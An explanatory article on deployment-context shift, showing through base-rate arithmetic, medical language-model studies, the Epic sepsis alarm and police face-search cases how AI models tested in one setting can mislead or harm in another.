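# Deployment-context shift: how AI models sold for general use cause harm in settings they were not tested for

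## What changes when a model is used in a new setting

Deployment-context shift is a difference between the setting in which a company tested an AI model and the setting in which a customer uses it. The settings may differ in who uses the model, what material they give it, what job it does, or how much depends on its answers. Doctors knew about this problem long before AI, since a blood test that works well in a specialist clinic can give misleading results in a family doctor's practice. Deployment-context shift has become more common because companies now sell general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task and have no single fixed use. A hospital, a police force and a ministry can all buy access to the same model, and the company that trained it may not have tested it in any of their settings.

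That company is the vendor, and the organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Between them there is often an integrator, a company that builds and sells a product based on the vendor's model. A vendor usually states an intended purpose, the use it names for the system in its documents and marketing. A foreseeable misapplication is a use that the vendor did not intend but could reasonably have expected. European and American law have their own versions of both ideas.

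### What a test result covers

Validation means measuring how well a model does a stated task on stated data, as evidence that it is fit for a stated use. For a model built to do one job, developers usually collect cases with known answers, train the model on most of them, and then count how often it is right on the rest. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, explain why this test can work well. The model has one objective, so evaluators know what to measure. They also know what inputs it will receive, so they can cover them in the test, and a second team with the same data can repeat the measurement.

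A model's test results are evidence about new cases only if those cases resemble the ones tested. Suppose a firm trains a program to find pneumonia on chest X-rays from three city hospitals, and it is right on 93% of the images held back for testing. That figure holds for a task (finding pneumonia), a population (adult patients of those hospitals), a kind of input (images from those hospitals' machines) and a way of using the output (a radiologist looks at the same image afterwards). It is no evidence about children, portable scanners or tuberculosis. The firm also doesn't know what happens in a clinic with no radiologist, where a nurse treats whatever the program reports. The program might do well in any of these cases, but nobody has tested it on them.

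### Four changes that can break it

The people a model serves can change. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that programs that detect melanoma are more accurate on lighter skin because lighter-skinned patients dominate the training data. It also notes that speech recognition does consistently worse for speakers of African American Vernacular English. A clinic or courthouse that serves mostly an under-represented group will get a worse product than the average score suggests, even if that score is correct.

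Sometimes a model's users stay the same but its inputs change. An expenses app tested on flat, scanned receipts may have to read crumpled ones photographed in a dim restaurant. Language models have similar problems. The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), a review by more than 100 experts, lists languages that are rare in the training data, unfamiliar interfaces and unusual problems among the things current systems handle badly.

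A new task is harder to notice, since the software looks the same. A traveller can be happy with a translation app that gives only the gist of a menu. A pharmacist who uses the same app to translate dosage instructions needs every number and every "not" to be right. *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a similar comparison between a program that screens job applications and one that scores criminal defendants. Both sort people into two groups, but an employer who wrongly lets an applicant through loses an hour on an interview, whereas a court that wrongly rates a defendant as high-risk may keep him in jail. A cut-off that suits the employer can be quite wrong for the court, even if the predictions are equally accurate.

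The fourth change is in how much weight someone gives to the model's output, while the model, the people and the inputs stay the same. For example, a bank might test a fraud detector whose alerts prompt staff to phone the customer. A year later, to save money, it lets the detector freeze accounts directly. The detector makes the same mistakes, but staff no longer catch them by phoning customers. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general rule that a system needs to be more reliable the more it acts alone, because moderate reliability may be enough when a person compensates for its failures.

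A cardiology trial shows how much can depend on the person overseeing a model. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found clinically significant hallucinations (invented output presented as fact) in 6.5% of the responses from AMIE, a medical language model. With a cardiologist overseeing the model, the two together made fewer errors overall. The researchers thought it premature to let such models work alone, which the trial did not test. Human oversight doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught, however, because people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without enough scrutiny. A hint from the model then becomes a decision without anyone choosing to make it one.

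### When most alarms are wrong

A change of population can also do damage in a way that has nothing to do with the quality of the model. Four terms are needed. Sensitivity is the share of people with a condition whom a test flags. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test correctly leaves alone. The base rate is the share of the population that really has the condition. Positive predictive value, or PPV, is the share of the test's alarms that are correct, and it depends on the other three:

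PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The top line counts the true alarms. The bottom line counts all alarms, true and false.

A hypothetical program looks for a heart-rhythm disorder with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The vendor tests it in a heart clinic, where one patient in five has the disorder, then sells it to the maker of a phone app. One in a hundred of the app's users has the disorder.

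| | Heart clinic | Phone app |
|---|---|---|
| People tested | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| With the disorder | 2,000 | 100 |
| True alarms | 1,800 | 90 |
| False alarms | 400 | 495 |
| PPV | 82% | 15% |

More than four in five alarms are correct in the clinic, but only two in thirteen are correct on the phone. The program hasn't deteriorated, and its overall accuracy, the share of all people it classifies correctly, is slightly higher on the phone (95%, against 94% in the clinic) because so many of the people it checks there are healthy, and it classifies most of them correctly. With these figures, most alarms are false when the base rate is below about 5%. Even if a vendor published honest measurements of sensitivity, specificity and accuracy, the app maker couldn't tell how likely an alarm was to be correct without working out the base rate among its own users.

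The problem can be worse than this example shows, because the example holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Patients who reach a specialist clinic tend to have more obvious or more advanced disease, which is easier to detect, so sensitivity often drops as well when a test moves to the general public. Real products can perform worse than expected on several measures at once, as hospitals found with a sepsis alarm from the American medical-records company Epic.

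A PPV of 15% may be very useful if an alarm leads to a cheap second test, but it is terrible if the alarm leads to surgery or an arrest. With a general-purpose model, the situation is often worse than in the table, because a deployer can make a detector by typing a question ("does this claim look fraudulent?") and act on the answers without anyone having measured its sensitivity or specificity.

### Who knows what

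A developer building a system for one purpose often works with the customer who will use it. Wang and colleagues argue that both sides then know the possible harms, or can at least foresee them. General-purpose models are built without this collaboration over a specific use, so developers and customers may not foresee the harms in a particular setting.

The vendor knows how it trained the model and how the model scored on tests. It may know that some of its customers are hospitals, but it usually doesn't know which wards use the model, on which patients, or what a nurse does when an alert appears. An integrator knows its trade and designs the product for it, but it did not train the model and may not know what went into it. It can even fine-tune the model (train it further on its own examples) without knowing how the vendor built it, and the vendor may never find out. The deployer knows the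 people and the stakes, and only the deployer is in a position to measure the base rate, but it tends to know the least about the model.

*Real-World AI Evaluation* (2026) calls the deployer's position the "decision-maker's dilemma" because agency heads, editors and compliance officers have to decide whether to deploy a system without solid evidence of how it behaves in their own settings. Some organisations are both integrator and deployer. Klarna, a payments company, runs a customer assistant on OpenAI's models, so it is better informed about its system than a clinic that buys a finished product from a reseller. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that even deployers may not fully anticipate how people will use what they have built. They want vendors to disclose whom they supply, and deployers to run evaluations close to the actual users.

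Wang and colleagues note that most legal liability covers only foreseeable harm, and that nobody holds telephone makers responsible for crimes that people plan by phone. They still do not excuse AI vendors that failed to foresee a harm, because a handful of companies control the models on which everyone downstream relies. *Governing General Purpose AI*, a policy brief from the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, warns that one model's shortcomings could pass into thousands of products built on it. The telephone comparison also seems weak where the vendor runs the model on its own servers and can inspect the requests, and weaker still where its sales staff pitched the product to the hospital. What a vendor could have known is a factual question whose answer differs from case to case.

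### Framing and portability

Wang and colleagues argue that a vendor cannot adequately identify the harms of a general-purpose model's uses by evaluating the model apart from those uses, however careful the evaluation is.

A language model learns to predict missing or following words, so it has no stated task on which evaluators can test it with held-back data. They instead measure general abilities, such as reasoning or language understanding, with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions, often multiple-choice. These questions seldom resemble the work that customers give the model. Each customer also changes the model's behaviour with its own prompts and fine-tuning, and uses it among its own staff, rules and clients. Wang and colleagues argue that harm comes from the combination of model and setting, so even a longer test of the model alone would miss part of the cause. They apply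 this argument to California's S.B. 1047, a vetoed bill that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. They think such rules target the wrong thing, and would rather regulate applications.

They make an exception for catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons, because a remedy after the event comes too late. For these risks, rules on the model itself can make sense if rules on uses are impractical, the danger is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs.

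Wang and colleagues build on a 2019 paper by Selbst and colleagues, which described five "traps" for researchers trying to make machine learning fair. Andrew Selbst and Suresh Venkatasubramanian worked on both papers. Wang and colleagues adopt the framing trap, the failure to model the whole system in which fairness (or safety) is supposed to hold. The 2019 paper gives the example of a risk score for defendants awaiting trial. Its makers promise that, at certain cut-offs, racial disparity in treatment will stay below some limit. But the score goes to judges, some of whom follow it blindly while others ignore it. If a judge overrides it more often for one kind of defendant than for another, the promise may be meaningless even though the makers calculated it correctly, because they modeled the software without the judge.

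The portability trap is the failure to see that a tool designed for one social setting can mislead or do harm in another. Selbst and colleagues trace it to the habits of programmers, who learn early that good code is reusable. A method for sorting cases into two classes can then seem equally suited to predicting loan defaults, reoffending and bad hires. They add that the problem can arise within a single field, since two courts may differ enough that a tool fitted to one doesn't suit the other. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) describes how researchers draw a boundary around a system, assume the same boundary fits another setting, and so end up treating pretrial detention like a lending decision.

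Portability roughly covers new people, new inputs and new tasks, while framing covers how much weight people give to the output. Portability is also the main selling point of a general-purpose model.

Testing a model on its own can still reveal some harms that affect many users. If a model drops the word "not" when it summarises documents, every customer who uses it for summaries has a problem, and the vendor can find that out without visiting any of them. The argument of Wang and colleagues therefore seems stronger against trusting good test results than against trusting bad ones, because a high score doesn't show that any particular use is safe.

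### Do broad tests carry over?

General-purpose models, however, have tended to improve at many tasks together, including ones nobody trained them for. If a few underlying abilities drive performance, a buyer should be able to use a broad enough set of tests to learn a good deal about a task the tests don't include.

The best evidence for the reply comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a field, and had a language model rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on them. They then ran 15 models on the questions and trained a simple predictor for each model to predict from the ratings whether it would get a question right. They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a predictor gives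 a higher probability of success to a question the model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The predictors averaged 0.84 on new questions from familiar tasks, 0.81 when entire tasks were withheld from training, and 0.75 when entire benchmarks were withheld.

Much therefore carries over, with a moderate loss at each step. Most of the loss was in the reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Zhou and colleagues attribute it to gaps in the range of questions and expect wider coverage to help. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plainer account of the work, gives a headline figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The nearest figures in the 2025 paper are AUROC scores of 0.88 and 0.87, on familiar tasks, and a buyer should probably go by the lower numbers. The study also partly supports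 the critics. An average benchmark score, which vendors usually advertise, is no better than chance at separating the questions a model will get right from those it will get wrong (an AUROC of 0.5). Nearly everything in the test was also a written question with a checkable answer, so few tasks involved interaction and none involved a confused user.

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) compares how well models handle medical scenarios alone and when members of the public use them. The researchers gave 1,298 British adults scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would. Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition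 in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. The models alone chose the correct course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, no better than the control group.

The transcripts show how information was lost between users and models. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out part of what the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the wrong suggestions around it. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, yet one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Exam questions on the same conditions didn't reveal these problems. In some scenarios,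 a model scored above 80% on the exam while its users scored below 20%. Replacing the participants with simulated patients didn't help much, because the simulated patients did better than the real participants.

The participants were acting out a script, and all three models date from 2024. A newer model that asks better questions may well close much of the gap, but no one could tell from an exam score whether it had.

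A trial in Kenya had mixed results. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomised 103 clinical officers, practitioners with a three-year diploma, to work with or without a language model in their records system, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice from the model's most serious alerts and rated 92% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. They also judged the officers' notes, diagnoses and treatment plans better with the model than without it. There had been reason to fear a severe shift, because most of the training data for such models comes from rich countries' health systems.

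Patients did not clearly benefit. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the group with the model and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were lower with the model, but chance could explain the difference. The officers fully followed the model's advice in only a fifth of the reviewed cases, and the experts thought their decision whether to follow it was unjustified in 72%. The model's medical knowledge seems to have applied fairly well in Nairobi, but much of its value did not reach patients.

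Results on tests before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world, a problem the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities, proposes field tests that start small and controlled and expand in stages, as drug trials do. This approach is sensible, but it is expensive and has limits. Simulations based on the Kenyan results suggested that detecting a modest difference in deaths or hospital admissions would take more than 100,000 patients, far more than most deployers could enrol before they put a system into use.

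## A sepsis alarm sold to hundreds of hospitals

The Epic Sepsis Model estimates how likely a hospital patient is to develop sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Patients are more likely to survive if doctors give antibiotics and fluids early, but the first signs are vague and easy to miss. Unlike a general-purpose model, it does one job, and hospitals buy it for that job, so nobody can blame its failures on a customer who used it for something unusual. This makes it the simplest kind of case, in which only the setting changes, although part of the trouble came from how Epic had defined the job.

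### How the alarm spread

Epic released the first version in 2018. The company had developed and tested it on about 405,000 patient encounters (visits or stays) at three health systems from 2013 to 2015, according to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The model is a logistic regression, which works like a weighted checklist. Each item in the patient's record, such as a fast heart rate or an order for antibiotics, adds or subtracts points, and a formula converts the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 or 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8.

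The model was easy for hospitals to adopt because it was built into Epic's records software, which already held the data it needed. More than half of American hospitals and health systems used that software. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported that by 2021 the sepsis model had 170 customers, representing hundreds of hospitals. Hospitals also had a reason to want it, since federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates. Customers had Epic's own accuracy figures but no independent ones to compare them with.

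### The Michigan test

Wong, Otles and colleagues described their 2021 paper, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, as the first independent validation. They checked the scores of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 (7%) of these patients' 38,455 hospitalisations between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers counted a case if the patient met the surveillance criteria of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), or had a diagnosis code for sepsis together with measured signs of inflammation and organ dysfunction.

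They found an area under the curve (AUC, which the previous section called AUROC) of 0.63, while Epic's documents and earlier studies with the company had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC here is the chance that a patient who developed sepsis scored higher than one who did not, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, so the AUC doesn't depend on the base rate or on which threshold a hospital chooses.

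Michigan Medicine used a threshold of 6. The published figures give these counts:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alarm | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It raised no alarm in 29,775 of the 35,903 hospitalisations without sepsis, a specificity of 83%. Of its 6,971 alarms, 843 were correct, a positive predictive value (PPV) of 12%. The formula in the previous section gives the same answer: (0.33 × 0.066) ÷ [(0.33 × 0.066) + (0.17 × 0.934)] = 0.12. The low base rate accounts for much of the low PPV. Even if the model had caught every case, with the same number of false alarms, only 29% of its alarms would have been correct. But the base rate can't explain the poor AUC.

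Staff who checked each flagged patient once would have seen about eight patients for every case of sepsis. If they had responded to every alarm to look for sepsis that would develop within four hours, they would have needed 109 checks per case, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*.

The alarms also added little to what clinicians already did. The model correctly flagged 843 patients, and all but 183 of them received antibiotics in time anyway, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. The model missed another 1,709 patients, 60% of whom received antibiotics in time. Neither the model nor the staff caught the remaining patients, roughly 680, in time.

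### Predicting what doctors already suspected

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the study's leaders, said that Epic and the researchers had defined sepsis differently. He didn't accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, although billing practices differ between hospitals and even between departments. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or lab work. If nobody noticed a patient's sepsis, Epic would usually have counted that patient as not having it.

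This definition is a particular problem because the model's inputs included antibiotic orders. When a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and an alarm then warns the doctor about sepsis they already suspected. A test that counts such alarms as successes will overstate the model's usefulness.

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered. They scored the same model three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan Medicine, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, excluding more of the later predictions each time.

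| Predictions counted | AUC | Sensitivity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before clinicians ordered tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

With the strictest method, 5% of alarms were correct. Since about 5% of hospitalisations involved sepsis, picking patients at random would have been roughly as accurate. Some of the decline occurred because a patient's record contains less information early in the stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model that ignored clinicians' orders, and its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. The Epic model's AUC fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47.

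The same model in the same hospital system could thus score above Epic's advertised range or worse than chance, depending on which predictions were counted. Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's probably came from this choice, and less from anything unusual about Michigan's patients. Hospitals wanted a warning before their doctors suspected sepsis, but Epic had tested whether the scores matched what doctors eventually concluded, which is easier. Both are called sepsis prediction, so a buyer could easily miss the difference.

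### Worse results where patients were sicker

*Factors Associated With Variability in the Performance* (Lyons, Hofford and colleagues, 2023) compared the model's performance at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters from 2020 to 2022. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

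Other things being equal, a higher base rate raises the share of alarms that are correct. But the researchers suggest that sepsis is harder to tell apart from a very sick patient's other problems. One clinician, for example, told MedCity News (2021) that the tool kept issuing alerts for a man with a fast-moving lung disease because he was short of breath and his heart was racing. Lyons and colleagues concluded that such models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, where sepsis may also be rarer.

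### Epic's reply

Epic objected that the Michigan researchers had picked a low threshold. In its view, that threshold would suit a rapid-response team that wants to check many patients, while attending doctors and nurses need a higher one. It also said that hospitals must tune the model before using it and that customers can see the full formula and accuracy data.

Epic's point about the threshold is weak, because 6 was within its own recommended range and the AUC of 0.63 doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model already missed two-thirds of sepsis cases at 6 and would have missed more. Epic's point about access is stronger. A hospital with capable data scientists could have studied the formula and training information, and perhaps spotted the problem with antibiotic orders. But it would still have had to test the model on its own patients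 to learn how well it worked for them.

Epic and the researchers both cited the 183 patients whom the model flagged and who did not get timely antibiotics. Epic saw them as people whom staff might otherwise have missed, while the researchers took the number as evidence that the model contributed little. Both readings are fair, but the model raised 38 alarms for each of these patients.

Epic had begun work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version uses Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and measured organ dysfunction. Epic said this definition did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, after the period Epic's data covers but two years before the first model's release,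 so Epic had time to test the model against it.

STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, based on company documents, that the new version also relies less on antibiotic orders and that Epic now recommends that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. The new version replaces the weighted checklist with gradient-boosted trees, a large set of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones.

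### How the second version performs

The second version predicts sepsis better than the first. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had first trained it on their own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which was consistent with the 0.83 to 0.86 that Epic had reported. The first version, running in the background on the same patients, scored 0.65 to 0.84. When the researchers counted only predictions made before clinicians acted, the second version still scored 0.80 to 0.90.

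Even so, most alarms were false. When the researchers set the threshold at each site to catch 60% of cases, the PPV was between 13% and 26%. That threshold ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's could get far more or far fewer alarms than it expected. Results were again weaker at the two sites made up only of large specialist centres.

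The 60% figure also excludes some patients. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, and at Michigan 30% of sepsis patients met the criteria in that window. If these patients count as missed, the share caught at Michigan drops to about 42%.

*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) found that a locally trained copy of the model still performed differently depending on how sepsis was defined. On 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in and around Boston, its AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 under three standard definitions. At the threshold that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, 11% of the encounters it flagged met the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis. When predicting sepsis within the next eight hours, the model did better in the emergency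 department (AUC 0.90) than in intensive care (0.76), where almost everyone is at high risk.

In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested the version without local training at three Tufts Medicine hospitals. Like most earlier researchers, they first judged the model by each patient's highest score, and found an AUC of 0.86. They then checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed a given score within eight hours. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were about 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to the experience of a nurse, who has to respond to alerts without knowing how the stay will end. Other teams got better results for individual predictions after local training, but they calculated them differently, so it's hard to tell how much the training helped.

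Sepsis-3 may also date the onset of sepsis too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and chose to start antibiotics an average of seven hours before the Sepsis-3 onset. At Mass General Brigham, the model's median warning came 3.4 hours before onset. Clinicians probably suspect sepsis sooner in a survey about it than on a busy ward, but a model can still predict the Sepsis-3 onset correctly and warn too late to change the treatment.

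Epic reported in August 2025 that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, used the second version of its sepsis model, while more than 100 organisations still used the first. A meta-analysis described in TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* found that the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic responded that most of the studies concerned its first-generation models. That is a reasonable defence of the new version, but the result is still a concern for hospitals that use the old one.

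### Testing by the buyer

Nearly everyone in this dispute, including Epic, recommends local validation, in which a hospital tests the model on its own patients before relying on it. Mass General Brigham did this by running the software for more than five months without showing its scores to staff. A silent trial like this lets a hospital choose an alarm threshold and estimate the number of alarms before staff have to respond to any. It also prevents the alarms from affecting the test results. A live alarm can prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and those orders then help the patient meet the definition of sepsis, which makes the alarm look correct.

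A silent trial can be short. The Tufts researchers collected 1,049 sepsis cases in eleven weeks. But a trial requires people who can extract the data, define the cases and interpret the results. Researchers from the University of California, San Francisco and Kaiser Permanente urged health systems to pay for such people in an editorial on the 2021 study, quoted by Fierce Healthcare. They also warned that more complex models might be too hard for hospitals to check, in which case developers would have to publish more or share their code and data. Small hospitals seem likely to need that help first.

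Local training makes the buyer's own test even more important. Two hospitals that train the second version on their own records get different models, so a good result at one is only indirect evidence about the model at the other. Wong and colleagues could not say how the model would have performed at their four sites without local training.

### What happened to patients

The first version missed many cases and raised a great many false alarms. Doctors ignored the alerts, or hospitals turned them off, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. The clinician who spoke to MedCity News described warnings that came two or three times a day and left nurses wondering whether they were failing the patient.

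It is much less clear whether the model injured anyone. A patient whose sepsis the model misses is no worse off than with no model, unless staff take the lack of an alarm as reassurance. Kamran and colleagues describe other ways the model could cause harm, such as by prompting unnecessary antibiotics or drawing attention away from patients who had sepsis but no alarm. They did not measure how often either happened, and none of these accuracy studies traced a death or injury to the model.

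The evidence of benefit is also thin. Epic told *Becker's Hospital Review* in 2024 that published studies had linked the first version to 44% lower odds of death from sepsis and to antibiotics about 40 minutes sooner. Dutta and colleagues, who knew of only one study suggesting better outcomes with the model, doubt the 44% figure. The study behind it compared patients before and after a hospital introduced the alert, and identified sepsis from billing codes. If staff became more aware of sepsis and diagnosed milder cases, the death rate among diagnosed patients would fall even if no additional patient survived. Another study, cited by Kamran and colleagues, found no improvement in the time to antibiotics. Neither Wong and colleagues nor Dutta and colleagues measured the second version's effect on deaths.

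## Face search results treated as grounds for arrest

Police use face search when they have a picture of a suspect but no name. The software compares the picture with a large collection of photographs of known people and returns the ones that look most like it. Suppliers and police rules usually call the result an "investigative lead only", meaning it suggests whom to look into but can't justify an arrest by itself. Hospitals used Epic's sepsis alarm for the purpose Epic sold it for, but in the cases below, officers broke the written rules by treating a search result as an identification.

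### How the software arrives at a name

The search starts with a probe image, the picture of the unknown person. The software finds the face in it, may resize or enhance it, and converts the features into a template, a numerical code. It compares this template with that of every photograph in the database and scores each pair for similarity. It then shows the operator the highest-scoring photographs as a ranked candidate list. According to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed for a Florida man, such a list may hold dozens or hundreds of faces, and the right person may be far down the list or missing from it.

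The score is easy to misread. Some systems express it as a percentage, others as a number between 0 and 1,000. A score of 93% means that two templates are close on that system's own scale, not that there is a 93% chance the two pictures show the same person.

The software discards candidates who score below a similarity threshold. As with the sepsis alarm, a higher threshold means fewer false matches but more misses, especially when the probe image is poor. A threshold also allows the software to return no candidates. If the operator sets no threshold and asks for the 20 best candidates, the software will return 20 every time. When the culprit isn't in the database, all 20 are innocent, including the one ranked first.

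Suppose police run 100 searches this way and look only at the top candidate. The culprit is in the database in 60 of the searches, and the software ranks him first in 54 of those, a success rate of 90%. The other 46 searches also produce a top candidate, who is always the wrong person. So the top candidate is right 54% of the time, which is good enough for a lead but not for an arrest.

A threshold reduces this problem, but a large database brings it back. The expected number of false matches in one search is the false match rate (how often photographs of two different people pass the threshold) multiplied by the number of people in the database. If the rate is *f* and the database holds *N* people, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. With a hypothetical rate of one in a million, and a culprit who isn't in the database, the results are:

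| People in database | Expected false matches | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 38,500,000 | 38.5 | almost 100% |

The database in the table's last row is roughly the size of FACES, a system that the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs for police across Florida. FACES held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, including mugshots and driving-licence photographs. Some people appear in it more than once, which the table ignores. Police like big databases because they are more likely to include the culprit, but they are also more likely to include someone else who looks very like him. A much stricter threshold would bring the number of false matches back down but would also miss more culprits.

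### Mugshots and surveillance stills

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the best-known accuracy tests of face recognition software. In its main tests, the submitted photo and the stored photo are often both mugshots, with the subject facing the camera in good light. NIST reported in 2018 that the most accurate programs in these tests failed to find the right person in only about 0.2% of searches of a database of 12 million people.

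A still from a shop's security camera may show a small, blurred face, half in shadow and turned away. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, reported in 2020 that one leading program's error rate rose from 0.1% on good mugshots to 9.3% on pictures taken "in the wild". Programs have improved since, but a police department that quotes the mugshot error rate for its surveillance stills is still using a result from a different kind of image.

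Tests of face recognition have repeatedly found more false matches for people of colour, women, and older and younger people, according to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). A threshold that rarely produces false matches in one group may therefore produce many more in another.

### Amazon's default setting

Amazon Rekognition is a general-purpose image-analysis service that customers call from their own software. It can label objects in photographs and compare faces, and in 2018 Amazon was also selling it to police. That July, in a test that cost $12.33, the ACLU built a database of 25,000 arrest photographs and searched it for all 535 members of Congress, using the default similarity threshold of 80%. Rekognition falsely matched 28 members to people in the photographs. Nearly 40% of the 28 were people of colour, who made up about 20% of Congress.

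The test involved about 13.4 million comparisons, so 28 false matches is an error rate of about one in 480,000. Even at that low rate, the errors affected one member in 19. At the same rate, a search of a database as large as FACES would return about 80 false matches.

Amazon objected to the 80% threshold, saying it was fine for recognising everyday objects but not for identifying individuals. It said police should use at least 95%, and soon raised that to 99%. Amazon also reported that in its own test on a database of more than 850,000 faces, a 99% threshold produced no false matches.

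The objection was fair about the software's abilities, but the ACLU had used the default setting, which Amazon did not require police to change. The sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, Amazon's best-known police customer, told Gizmodo in 2019 that it neither set nor used a threshold. Its deputies got five candidates for each search, however low the scores. Amazon's test at 99% therefore had little bearing on the results they saw.

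In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended police use of Rekognition's face comparison for a year, saying this might give Congress time to pass rules. In May 2021 it extended the suspension until further notice. Amazon could have stopped police from using the product earlier, but had instead advised them on how to use it.

### Robert Dillon and the "93% match"

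Late on 2 November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. Nine months later, a sheriff's deputy arrested Robert Dillon for it. Dillon, a commercial crabber, lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. Most of what follows comes from the amended complaint in Dillon's lawsuit, which gives his side.

An officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage with his phone, apparently by pointing it at the screen. The suspect's face was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Scott O'Connell, the lead investigator, circulated pictures to nearby agencies, and James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran them through a face search. O'Connell wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. Dillon's lawyers believe Walters did not tell O'Connell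 how many candidates the search had returned, how the others had scored, or that the pictures were poor.

Jacksonville Beach police had a written order that called FACES results "strictly investigative leads". It told officers to act on the department's own determination of identity, not solely on the search, but didn't explain what that determination required. O'Connell requested a line-up of six photographs, and the restaurant's manager picked Dillon and wrote that she was 100% sure. The warrant application cited both the search and the line-up.

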